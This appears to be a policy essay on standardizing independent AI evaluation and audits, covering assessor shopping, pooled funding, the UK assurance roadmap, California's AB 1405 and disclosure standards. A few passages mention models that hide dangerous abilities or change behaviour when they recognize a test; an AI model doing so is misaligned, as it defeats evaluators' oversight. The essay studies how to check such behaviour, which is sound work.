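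Bad assessments can drive out good ones when customers can't tell them apart. Suppose a thorough assessment costs $500,000, a superficial one costs $50,000, and both let a developer advertise its model as "independently assessed". The developer that pays for the thorough one spends an extra $450,000 without gaining any more of its customers' trust. In Larson's account, this problem led the early professions to standardize their training.

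Second, people improve standards by using them. Sharma argues that professions begin with crude rules against the worst practices and develop more sophisticated ones later. Fathom similarly wants standards to be "floors, not ceilings", with evaluators free to do more. Some minimum standards need hardly any settled science. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations formed in December 2025, has a standard called AEF-1 under which evaluators disclose who they are, what they examined, what access they lacked and any limits on publication. An evaluator can report all this without knowing the best way to elicit a model's abilities.

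The case for codifying now is strongest for disclosure rules like these. It is weaker for tests, because firms that all run the same poor test will get comparable but wrong results. Using a test also improves it only if someone notices its mistakes. Engineers find out when a bridge falls down, but evaluators may never learn that a model hid a dangerous ability.

Some of the people making this case would gain from codification. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists authors from METR, Apollo Research, the testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed a standard for insuring AI. All of these could get more work if audits became compulsory. AVERI, the nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier auditing, has received money from Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for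 independent safety audits* (2026). These financial interests don't make the argument wrong, and evaluators are also most likely to know how bad current assessments are. But Larson would expect an occupation to call for standards at this stage whether or not its methods were ready.

### Who pays the assessor

The main objection is that under the leading proposals for independent verification, developers would typically choose and pay the organizations that certify them, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out. A strict verifier could lose business to a lenient one.

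Shopping around can do harm even if every verifier is honest. Suppose that a model is unsafe, and that each of five verifiers has a 10% chance of passing it by mistake. If the developer must use one verifier and accept the result, the chance of a wrong pass is 10%. If it can try all five and keep the best result, and their errors are independent, the chance is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

In practice the verifiers would probably share some blind spots, so the increase would be smaller. But nobody in this example has taken a bribe or even softened a report.

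If certification helps companies in court, as it would in Connecticut, a developer could shop for a defence against lawsuits as well as a good report. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

In response to the objection, Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and auditing firms from depending heavily on one client. Regulators in other fields have often set the threshold for dependence at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist auditor could easily exceed it. Payment should not depend on the audit's result either, but an auditor who hopes for repeat business may still feel pressure. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards other payment models by the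 end of 2026, but did not recommend a particular one.

Supporters of regulatory markets can reply that governments would discipline lenient regulators. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses a game-theory model to study which incentives would work. It recommends that governments reward private regulators by default and withhold the reward from those that miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. This could counteract the developer's influence, but only if the government has its own inspectors who can find what the regulator missed.

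#### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to rotate between companies after a set period. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, $10 million would buy at least 16 AAL-1 audits.

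The cost seems manageable, and the plan would break the direct link between a good report and the next contract. The weak point is control of the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run it, but they also want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring the founding members together and provide the first money. If contributions were voluntary, a company unhappy with its assessments could stop paying. A compulsory levy would prevent that, though it would require a law.

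#### Assignment by a third body

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Industry fees would pay for the work. Garcia and Siegel Singh would prefer not to rely on federal agencies alone, because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the agencies' independence.

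Assigning auditors is the most direct way to stop developers from shopping for one who will pass them. In the example with five verifiers, it would bring the chance of a wrong pass back down to 10%, as long as the developer couldn't reject the result and ask for another auditor. But the fee scheme is opt-in, so the developers with most to hide might stay out. Also, only two or three organizations may be able to test for some dangers, which would leave the clearinghouse with little choice. Assignment would work much better if audits were compulsory and there were more auditors.

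#### Liability insurance

The Institute for Law & AI essay instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. While a verifier that passes an unsafe model may lose some reputation, an insurer may have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to hire strict assessors. Another Institute for Law & AI piece compares this to fire insurance, where a company that insures a whole street has a reason to care whether a fire spreads between houses, even though each homeowner has little.

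Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably won't work unless courts would hold developers liable, since a developer that does not owe damages has nothing to insure.

Insurance also works less well for the largest risks. Suppose an accident would cause $100 billion of damage, but the policy pays out at most $1 billion. If better auditing cut the yearly chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5%, it would save the insurer $5 million a year in expected claims and save society $500 million a year in expected damage. The insurer would pay for a $1 million audit but not a $20 million one, even if only the $20 million audit would reduce the risk that much. Brundage and colleagues also expect insurance to help mainly with ordinary operational risks, and not with the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

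Insurers would need good assessments before they could price AI insurance. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers can't see which models their clients use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never built a system for verifying their clients' security. Mandatory AI insurance could create demand for rigorous audits, but it would not produce the methods for conducting them.

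Assigning assessors to developers therefore looks like the best answer to assessor shopping, with compulsory pooled fees to fund it and insurance as a supplement where losses are insurable. Even then, assessors would depend on developers for access and computing power. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units AI companies use to bill for their models. That is about the estimated cost of an entire AAL-1 audit, and OpenAI, the company under investigation, paid for the tokens.

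## The case for certifying people first and leaving methods open

Pooled fees and assigned assessors would change who hires and pays the assessor. Another approach is to first set out what assessors should know and how they should behave, and leave the choice of tests open until the field agrees on which ones work. The UK government's roadmap of September 2025 is the clearest version of this plan.

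The government's aims are partly economic. It put the British AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024, measured as gross value added (roughly what firms produce, less what they spend on supplies), and projected more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if companies overcome the barriers to adopting AI. That would require growth of about 30% a year. Such forecasts are very rough. BCS's June 2026 announcement of the roadmap's consortium repeated the £18.8 billion figure, but also quoted Sue Daley of techUK, who saw potential for six-fold growth over the next decade, which would mean a market of about £6 billion.

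### People, processes or firms

The government considered certifying the people who assess AI systems, the procedures they use, or the firms they work for. It left certifying AI products out of the exercise.

A scheme for people could use certification or registration. As the government defines them, certification lets someone develop expertise in a subject, usually through training, while a register admits people whose existing skills, knowledge and experience meet a professional standard.

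A process certificate would cover one procedure, such as a bias audit. Customers would know better what they were buying, and foreign customers might recognize the certificate if it were based on an international standard. Accreditation would cover the whole firm, and UKAS would check that the firm was competent, impartial and consistent.

The government worried mainly that certifying processes might mean "inferring consensus where it does not exist". It cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Officials who certified the usual methods in 2025 could easily have certified some of those metrics. Certificates are also slow to get and hard to change. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed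 out because of the cost. An AI assurance firm that improved its test during the approval process might have to choose between using the better test and getting the certificate.

Accrediting firms posed a different problem. Their services vary so much that the government thought it would be hard to write general requirements for their practices and skills. It thought the most feasible near-term check would be on a firm's management system, meaning the arrangements the firm uses to deliver a consistent service. But a well-organized firm can still run a test that measures the wrong thing. There were also few standards for accredited bodies to certify against.

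The remaining option was to certify people. Certified staff would give customers some reason to trust a firm, and newcomers would know which qualifications were worth having. The government pointed to the UK Cyber Security Council, which has a common standard of competence and commitment for the whole occupation and separate specialisms within it. But it thought setting up a regulated professional body immediately might be premature, because training was patchy and nobody had settled the boundaries between AI assurance and data science, cybersecurity or privacy work.

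Before certifying anyone, the consortium would spend its first year on a code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assessors need. It could then work towards certifying or registering individuals, perhaps starting with AI auditors, since auditing is relatively mature. Certifying processes and accrediting firms would come later, when the market was ready, but the government set no date for either.

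### What the consortium has to produce

The government convened the consortium in June 2026 for an initial period of one year. BCS leads it, and the other core members are UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL, Britain's national measurement institute), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. BCS divides the work into five parts:

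| Area | Due in the first year |
|---|---|
| Skills | A framework of the skills and knowledge that practitioners need |
| Ethics and registration | A voluntary code of ethics and a registration process |
| Information access | Requirements for what assessors should be able to see |
| Data standards | Recommendations on which standards to adopt and how to make the British framework work abroad |
| Building the profession | A vision paper and recommendations, including on certification versus registration |

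techUK describes who does the rest of the roadmap's work. NPL and the AI Security Institute are responsible for measurement and innovation, and techUK runs an advisory group of companies that build, buy and use AI.

The information map may be the most useful of these products for assessors. Some assessments require only documents, while others require access to a model's inner workings. Clients may refuse access to protect commercial secrets, or hand over far more than the assessor needs and create a security risk. One technical solution is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where an outsider can test a model without taking it away. The AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have piloted one.

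In July 2026, when the consortium had barely started, Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and abolished its sponsor, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had written the roadmap. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, according to its fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), which doesn't mention AI assurance or the consortium. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) reported that the business department had taken over AI adoption, and worried that Burnham had spread AI policy too thinly for anyone to keep control of it. One consultant who works with the government told Ball that they had given up on getting anything done before September or October.

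There was some continuity, though. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who had announced the consortium, became the first AI minister to attend cabinet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*). In September, BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, told a conference in Edinburgh that BCS was still leading the consortium. On 30 November, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026) described delivery of the roadmap as "well underway".

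The reorganization seems to have changed who is responsible for the plan, but not the plan itself. However, Buckley mentions no finished code, skills framework or information map, and the consortium is probably still drafting them halfway through its year. The clearest result so far is NPL's launch of its Centre for AI Measurement. Whoever inherits the consortium will have to decide by mid-2027 whether to extend it, and later who should pay for a register.

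BCS also has an interest in the outcome because it already offers professional registration and chartered status. Its policy recommendations include requiring AI practitioners to register, ideally as chartered professionals. After the government published the roadmap, BCS said the plan reflected its members' long-standing recommendations. Larson would find this unsurprising. BCS may still be right that registration would help, but it would be odd to let an organization that provides registration be the main judge of whether to choose it over another scheme.

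### Judgement in place of an agreed test

Suppose a hospital wants an independent assessment of an AI tool that summarizes patients' notes, and experts disagree about the best way to test such tools. A professional code could still require the assessor to disclose that they advised the supplier last year. It could also require them to turn down the job if they know nothing about clinical records, and to tell the hospital if the supplier refused to share its error logs. These duties would apply whichever test the assessor chose. If someone published a better test next month, the assessor could adopt it without waiting for a committee to amend the code.

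The main argument for certifying people first is that ethics, independence and at least some kinds of competence do not depend on a settled method, and assessors can use their judgement until there is one. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that Logan made a version of this argument in Edinburgh. Logan said that doctors, lawyers and engineers all have duties beyond technical skill, and that professionals have to "exercise judgment rather than simply follow instructions", which sometimes means making an awkward challenge.

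Accountants have worked in a similar way for years. In *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), ICAEW, a professional body for accountants in England and Wales, welcomes the government's attention to independence, competence and ethics. Esther Mallowah, its head of technology policy, says that assessors can already apply ISAE 3000 to AI. This general international standard covers assurance work other than audits of past accounts, so practitioners can use it on many subjects without a separate manual for each. Mallowah adds that it is debatable how far the standard is sufficient for AI.

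One weakness of the argument is that the code would be voluntary. If a supplier asks a registered assessor to leave out an embarrassing result and the assessor refuses, the supplier can hire someone who isn't on the register. The refusal protects the public only if customers, insurers or regulators insist on registered assessors. Sharma's compulsory licence for engineers would give a refusal more force, but it would also require much more confidence in the licensing body.

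The other is that an assessor's judgement can make up for missing rules but not for missing knowledge. Even an honest, independent assessor may have no way to tell whether a model behaved better because it recognized a test. Leaving methods open is sensible only if somebody is improving them. The government set aside £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund, equal to about 1% of the market's estimated value in 2024. NPL's new centre is part of this effort, and in September 2026 it was still asking assessors, developers and buyers which testing problems it should tackle first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). That fits the staged plan quite well, but it also shows how early the work on methods is.

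### What would the examiner mark?

Unlike a code of ethics, a certificate of competence requires an exam. If experts disagree about what a good assessment looks like, an examiner would probably struggle to tell a good candidate from a bad one. The government rejected process certificates for now because best practice was still emerging, and the same objection applies to any exam that asks candidates to show best practice.

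Supporters can reply that much of the necessary knowledge is already settled. A study by the government and the Alan Turing Institute found that every AI audit role required knowledge of risks and how to reduce them, legal and ethical requirements, and the relevant sector. Examiners know how to test people on data protection law or basic statistics. They could also borrow from existing frameworks. One expert quoted in ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from* recommends the Skills Framework for the Information Age, partly because industry keeps it up to date.

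Examiners can also mark mistakes without agreeing on an ideal method. They could give candidates a report in which a model is judged harmless after 20 attempts with its safeguards switched on, and ask what is wrong with it. A good candidate would notice that 20 attempts cannot rule out a fairly rare failure, and that the safeguards may be hiding a dangerous ability. The errors reviewers found in the COVID-19 tools were this basic. An exam that kept out people who make such errors would be worth having, even if it couldn't identify the best evaluators.

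This reply works for a minimum standard. It is less convincing for a certificate that customers will take as proof of skill in AI assurance. The exam would mostly test statistics, law and careful reading, and a candidate could do well on it but still be poor at drawing out a model's hidden abilities. Larson's account of nineteenth-century doctors is a warning, because they beat the homeopaths without having better results to show.

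A syllabus also cannot leave methods entirely open. If the exam includes a question on elicitation, someone has to write a marking guide, and candidates will learn what it contains. The government found that assurance firms rely on training their own auditors because useful courses are scarce and expensive. A skills framework based on current practice could therefore make a few firms' habits the profession's standard of competence. It may have competition, since the IAPP, a private association, published its own framework for AI governance roles in September 2026, as Casovan describes in *AI Governance Skills Framework*.

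Individuals may also be the wrong unit to examine. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* says that even an audit of how a company manages its AI takes technical, auditing, ethical, legal and industry skills that one person is unlikely to have. If the job needs a team, it would make more sense to assess the team, which is closer to the accreditation of firms that the government postponed. Supporters of certifying individuals could propose specialisms, as in cybersecurity, and a lead assessor who knows when to call in someone else. That is plausible, but somebody would still have to check that the whole team was good enough.

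The consortium could find out fairly cheaply whether examiners have anything consistent to mark. It could ask pairs of experienced evaluators to grade the same candidates' work separately, and then compare the results with what chance would produce. Suppose each examiner passes 80% of candidates. If their decisions had nothing to do with each other, they would still agree in

0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

of cases. Agreement of 75% would therefore be much less impressive than it sounds. Statisticians often correct for chance with a measure known as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it would be

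(0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.22

If agreement between examiners were low, a pass would depend heavily on who did the marking. High agreement would be more reassuring, although examiners who all trained at the same firm might agree and still be wrong.

Until somebody does this, a register based on conduct is easier to defend than a certificate of competence. BCS already considers a register a likely way for practitioners to show that they follow the code. An entry would mean that the assessor had accepted duties and could perhaps lose the listing for breaking them. It would be hard to get customers to read it that way, because a hospital manager who sees "registered AI assurance professional" on a report will probably assume that someone has checked whether the holder can do the tests.

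## The case against codifying yet

Opponents of early registration share the worry about the hospital manager who reads too much into a title. Others would also put off codifying AI assessment, but for different reasons. Government testers have said the science is too young to certify a model as safe. Business groups have argued that a register of auditors would mislead buyers while there are no standards to judge the auditors by. Some academic critics think that treating a developer's tests as standards gives the developer authority it hasn't earned. A reader can accept any one of these objections and reject the rest.

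### Testing a model without certifying it

The UK AI Security Institute has tested more frontier models than almost anyone outside the companies that build them. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, by which the institute meant confident assurance that a particular system is safe. The institute wrote this between the Seoul AI summit of May 2024 and February 2025, when it changed its name from the AI Safety Institute.

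It had several reasons for caution. Its staff could not claim that their elicitation came close to what a determined attacker might get out of a model. Models' scores varied greatly between kinds of hacking task, so a low score on one kind was weak evidence about the others. Red-teamers usually tried each scenario only once. And because testing directly whether a model can cause mass harm would be dangerous, testers had to use safer substitutes and then show that the substitutes were relevant.

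The AI Security Institute was also piloting tiered testing. Testers start with automated tests, which take a few days. If the results are worrying, they spend one or two weeks on manual elicitation and some expert red-teaming, then perhaps several more weeks on full red-teaming and uplift studies. This saves a lot of work if the quick tests catch what the slow ones would find. The institute said that how far they do is an open scientific question.

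Suppose that one model in ten has some dangerous ability. A quick test detects it in 70% of the models that have it, and raises a false alarm for 10% of the models that don't. The chance that a model is dangerous even though it passed is

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 3.6%

A pass lowers the estimated risk from 10% to under 4%, which is worth knowing. But if the test detects only 40% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the risk only to about 6.9%. A tester who doesn't know the test's detection rate can honestly report the result but not certify the model.

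The institute's statement is about two years old and it may not say the same today, but others later took a similar view. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum (2025) called the third-party ecosystem for frontier models "relatively nascent" and wrote that assessment methods were still changing along with the models. A month later the UK government, which runs the institute, declined to certify assurance processes for much the same reason. The Forum's opinion is weaker evidence because it represents developers, who may prefer to delay outside scrutiny. The institute would probably have gained influence from the power to certify models, which makes its caution more believable.

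However, the institute never concluded that testing should wait, because it thought independent evaluations were already useful for checking developers' claims, improving safeguards and warning governments about new risks. It released its testing software, Inspect, for others to use. It even hoped to define in advance which test results would put a model over a danger threshold, which is a form of codification.

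The science is too immature for anyone to certify that a model is safe, but it can support narrower conclusions, such as Brundage and colleagues' example that three weeks of testing produced no evidence of a particular danger. A government could require developers to commission tests and publish the results without giving a pass any legal value. Problems arise when a pass does have legal value, as it would in Connecticut, where certification could help a developer defend itself in court.

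### A register with no standard behind it

In July 2025 a California senate committee held a hearing on AB 1405, a bill to make AI auditors register with the state. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called it "premature". She argued that the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors, and that a registry without them "will breed distrust". These quotations come from an AI-written summary, Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), but committee staff recorded the same argument in the California Senate Governmental Organization Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). According to the staff, the Chamber and its allies expected audits to be costly and inconsistent, and wanted the state to encourage voluntary audits or self-assessments first.

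The Chamber represents businesses that could have to pay for audits and live with the findings. Under its alternative, they could go on assessing themselves. The software industry's trade association, BSA (2025), opposed the bill too, on the ground that AI auditing was "immature", and preferred tools such as impact assessments. It's reasonable to suspect that some of these opponents dislike audits in general, and not just bad ones. But the state's accountancy board, which doesn't sell AI, also predicted inconsistency in who would perform the audits and how, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). (Accountants might want the work for themselves, so the board wasn't neutral either.)

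The Chamber's coalition was wrong to describe AB 1405 as a mandatory auditing regime. The bill regulates the people who do audits under other state laws, and doesn't itself require any company to have an audit. There were no such auditing laws for private AI systems at the time, although a separate bill, AB 1018, proposed one.

The argument about misleading buyers is much better. Suppose half the auditors on the market are competent, and a careful company that asks for references and reads old reports picks a competent one 80% of the time. The state then opens a register that admits everyone who fills in the forms. If the company assumes that registered auditors are competent and stops checking, its chance of picking a competent one drops to 50%, even though the register contains no false information.

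The bill's wording adds to this problem because it requires registered auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards". If nobody has agreed on any, the phrase could come to mean whatever the largest firms already do.

A register can still help buyers before there are standards, if auditors have to explain their work. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) quotes advice from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, that auditors without consensus standards should "show their work" so that others can evaluate them. At the July hearing, the bill's author accepted an amendment that would require auditors to document any claims about how well their protocols work. A company that compared those documents might choose a competent auditor more than 80% of the time. Few buyers will read them closely, but journalists, researchers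 and rival auditors might.

Staff of an Assembly committee had already answered a similar complaint from BSA. They said firms such as Holistic AI and BABL AI were selling audits anyway, largely because New York City required them for hiring tools. They conceded that auditing had no comprehensive standard, but noted that developers' testing of their own systems was "equally unregulated", as CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records. This is a fair reply to the Chamber, because if a lack of standards makes an outside audit untrustworthy, it should make a company's self-assessment at least as untrustworthy.

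Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, also planned to supply some of the missing standards. In a California State Senate press release, she described working with Senator Jerry McNerney, whose SB 813 dealt with independent verification organizations, towards a system of "independent, verified auditors and known standards". BSA had opposed the register because standards were missing, but in August 2026 it also called SB 813, the state's plan for providing them, premature. It wanted California to build on national and international standards and accreditation instead of creating its own system. This view is coherent, since a software company selling in many places would rather not meet a different standard in each.

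AB 1405 became law in September 2026. Legislators had moved the start date from January 2027 to January 2029, which gives auditors and standards bodies two more years and partly addresses the Chamber's objection. The Chamber still opposed the bill in August. Anthropic, which could well have to hire registered auditors, supported it.

#### Loopholes in a published standard

Written standards can mislead people, even disclosure rules such as the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 lets evaluators with close ties to AI companies present themselves as independent.

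He imagines a man who founds an AI company with his sister and asks their father to invest. The man gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organization with money from the father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, plus equity. The man worries that he would lose the job and any future invitation to evaluate if he wrote a critical report, so he writes a favourable one.

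According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. Evaluators must disclose if a competitor owns part of their organization, but the standard doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling the organization. Donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Most of these are drafting faults that a second edition could fix. AB 1405, for instance, already forbids auditors to negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. The evaluator's hope of being invited back is harder to fix, because disclosing it doesn't remove it. Assigning evaluators to developers would address it better than a longer disclosure form.

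### Tests that borrow the authority of standards

Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that companies and governments talk about AI evaluations as if they were standards, and that this gives the people who write the evaluations a kind of authority that standards bodies have to earn. They are more concerned with who chooses the tests than with whether the tests are accurate.

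Most standards are voluntary, so a standards body has to persuade companies and the public to trust them. It does this partly through technical expertise and partly through its procedures. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for example, has strict voting rules, requirements for balanced representation and a process for dealing with objections.

Other industries usually agree on a standard first and then evaluate products against it, whereas in AI the evaluation comes first and often serves as the standard. A company or research group can release a new benchmark without consulting anyone outside. New benchmarks appear constantly, and there is little agreement about which to use for what, so developers can choose those that suit them.

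People nevertheless describe these evaluations in language that suggests agreement. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made evaluations central to its work. OpenAI has written about creating "industry-wide standards to protect children", and about rigorously evaluating content to avoid reinforcing stereotypes. Abdu and Jacobs think this language makes evaluations seem neutral and widely accepted even though nobody has gone through the process that would justify that impression.

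If an evaluation counts as a standard, whoever wrote it starts to look qualified to set standards. A company that publishes a test for bias, for example, seems to have shown that it understands bias. AI developers then make decisions that might have gone to legislators or to specialists in civil rights, consumer protection or privacy, and those decisions look technical.

A safety leaderboard that Hugging Face introduced in 2024 let visitors tick boxes for "Ethics", "Fairness" and "Privacy" and compare models' scores. To produce a fairness score, somebody had to decide which groups to compare, which kinds of unfairness to count and how much each one mattered. Visitors who saw the score could easily miss that anyone had made those choices.

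Abdu and Jacobs also criticize the claim that testing is too immature. They quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing and auditing AI was "in its infancy" compared with aircraft and cars, and asked for more money for measurement. They read this as a case for delaying regulation while keeping technical experts, many of whom work for developers, in charge. That reading may be a little unfair to Amodei, who wanted the money so that a testing regime would work. Still, opponents of early codification can disagree widely. The AI Security Institute and the Chamber both cited the field's immaturity, an argument that Abdu and Jacobs distrust.

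Their evidence is mostly quotations from companies, officials and nonprofits. It shows convincingly how people talk about evaluations, but not that this talk changed any official's decision. Evaluators also don't have to push domain experts aside. At the AI Security Institute, for instance, domain experts wrote the marking guides for automated tests and took part in red-teaming.

The argument is also stronger for fairness tests than for hacking tests. Security specialists can largely agree on whether a model broke into a network, but no similar group could settle what a fair model is, because that depends on values as well as facts. A government could therefore codify the scoring of a hacking test with a fairly small technical committee, while a fairness test would need much wider consultation. Even for hacking, somebody outside the developer should have a say in how much risk is acceptable.

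Abdu and Jacobs don't think that sending evaluations through a standards body would solve the problem on its own. Large companies have long influenced standards by funding the research behind them, filling committee seats or backing complicated rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Abdu and Jacobs do want standards eventually, with the public represented and the goals agreed before anyone writes the tests, so they object mainly to codifying developers' existing tests. They may underestimate how long this would take. Including more groups makes a standard more legitimate but slower to write, and developers will be choosing their own tests in the meantime.

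### Organizations that adapt to the auditor

Michael Power's *The Audit Society* raises another problem, which could arise even if everyone agreed on the standard. Power, an accounting scholar, wrote it after audits had spread from company accounts to British hospitals, universities and local government in the 1980s and 1990s. Auditors could rarely judge directly whether a doctor or lecturer was doing good work, so they checked the organization's own systems of control, and organizations changed to give them something to check.

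Power described two ways this can go wrong, which he called decoupling and colonization. In decoupling, an organization produces separate paperwork to satisfy the auditor while its real work carries on as before. An AI developer's compliance team might keep excellent risk files that the people deciding on a release never open. In colonization, the audit changes the real work, sometimes for the worse. A safety team might replace three weeks of open-ended red-teaming, which could find nothing, with a benchmark that is certain to produce a score for the file.

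This criticism applies most directly to management-system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. Paperwork would be less likely to satisfy an auditor who repeats the company's own tests, as in Brundage and colleagues' second level of assurance.

Power's book is better at explaining how audits fail than at showing how often they do. Some changes that auditors cause are also improvements. If auditors prompt a developer to record exactly which version of a model it tested, the record will also help its engineers after an accident. To check whether risk assessments are decoupled from decisions, an auditor could ask the company for a release that it delayed or changed because of one. If the company can't name any from the past several years, the assessments probably aren't affecting its decisions.

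### What happens during the wait

All these objections are weaker than they look if the alternative to codifying is that developers decide for themselves how to test their models. The Federation of American Scientists clearinghouse proposal objects that claims about AI safety still depend entirely on developers' own evaluations or on assessors the developers picked. Companies keep releasing models, and for each one somebody has to decide how many attempts to run, how much effort to put into elicitation and what score is too high.

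Those private choices can become rules without any public decision, even when people want to keep methods open. One developer might publish its results in a certain format, others might copy it so that customers can compare them, and insurers might then ask for the same figures. By the time a committee starts writing a standard, or a California auditor looks for a "widely recognized" one, the only candidate may be the habits of a few companies.

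The one real advantage of private methods is that a developer can replace a bad test tomorrow, while a regulator might need years. But a developer can just as quickly drop a good test that gives an unwelcome result, and outsiders may never find out. Requiring developers to publish their methods and explain any changes would keep most of the flexibility and make dropped tests harder to hide. The objections about immature science and misleading registers have little force against this rule. Abdu and Jacobs might still object that the developer was choosing the test, but other people could see the choice and dispute it.

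Codifying badly is still a danger. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned in September 2026 that a poorly built scheme could overlook the most consequential ways AI creates risk, or the harms that most affect people. It gave the example of New York City's audit law for hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The warning implies that the designers of a useful scheme should start from the harms they want to prevent, include the systems and uses where those harms occur, and check afterwards whether anyone's behaviour has changed. A scheme that begins with whichever tests are available would probably fail the first of these conditions.

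People who want to wait could make their case much stronger by naming the evidence that would change their minds. The AI Security Institute's open question suggests one way to get it, which is to run both the quick and the slow tests on the same models and count how often the quick ones missed something the slow ones found. If the slow tests found a dangerous ability in 30 models and the quick tests caught all 30, the true miss rate would probably be below about 10%, using the usual 95% confidence level. Finding 30 such models would be difficult, especially if many are closely related and share the same weaknesses. This evidence could take years to collect, and the tests might change in the meantime. California's legislators instead set a date, requiring auditors to register from January 2029 whether or not anyone has agreed on standards by then.

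## Which evaluation and audit tasks can be standardized

A committee could write good standards for part of an AI auditor's work today. For other parts, it would have to guess which of several disputed methods will turn out to be right. It therefore makes more sense to judge each task separately than to ask whether AI evaluation as a whole is ready. Five questions can help:

1. Is the property defined? Two teams that set out to measure "cyber capability" might end up measuring different things, such as skill at puzzles and skill at breaking into networks.
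2. Do independent teams get the same result? The fairest check is a team that has only the written instructions and has never worked with the people who wrote them.
3. Is the error known? Evaluators should be able to estimate how far off a result might be, and how often the test misses a real danger.
4. Does the method outlast the time needed to revise a standard? If a committee takes two years to replace a test that models outgrow in six months, evaluators will spend 18 months out of every 24 running a test that tells them little.
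5. Does it still work when the developer and the model know it? A developer can train a model on a published test, and a model that recognizes a test may change its behaviour.

These questions are a new synthesis, and no standards body has adopted them. The closest earlier work is *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), which called for European standards to promote four qualities: internal validity (a result is true of the test itself), external validity (it also holds outside the test), reproducibility, and portability (other institutions can run the test on their own equipment). Paskov and colleagues warned that rigid standards could do harm in such a young field, and proposed a standing taskforce to keep revising them. The questions about revision time and gaming are a way to check a single task for that risk.

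### Reporting who tested what

The description of a test is the easiest thing to standardize. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form for this, based on 25 earlier papers. Auditors would state who did the work, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the results. They would also justify the main choices and state the assumptions and limitations.

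Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for full information. The average was 0.86. Reports scored fairly well on what the evaluators had tested (1.25) and badly on access (0.35). The lowest score, 0.15, was for the selection and payment of evaluators. Only three reports, all from developers, gave any information about this. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes scored zero on it, even though independence is these organizations' main selling point.

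Standardizing the disclosure form requires no new science. Two people who fill it in for the same audit should give nearly the same answers. Readers will still want to know who paid for a test after today's models are obsolete. A developer that studies the form to look good will mostly end up disclosing more, but it could also give accurate but misleading answers, as Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 allows. Finding out how common such answers are would require comparing a sample of them with the contracts.

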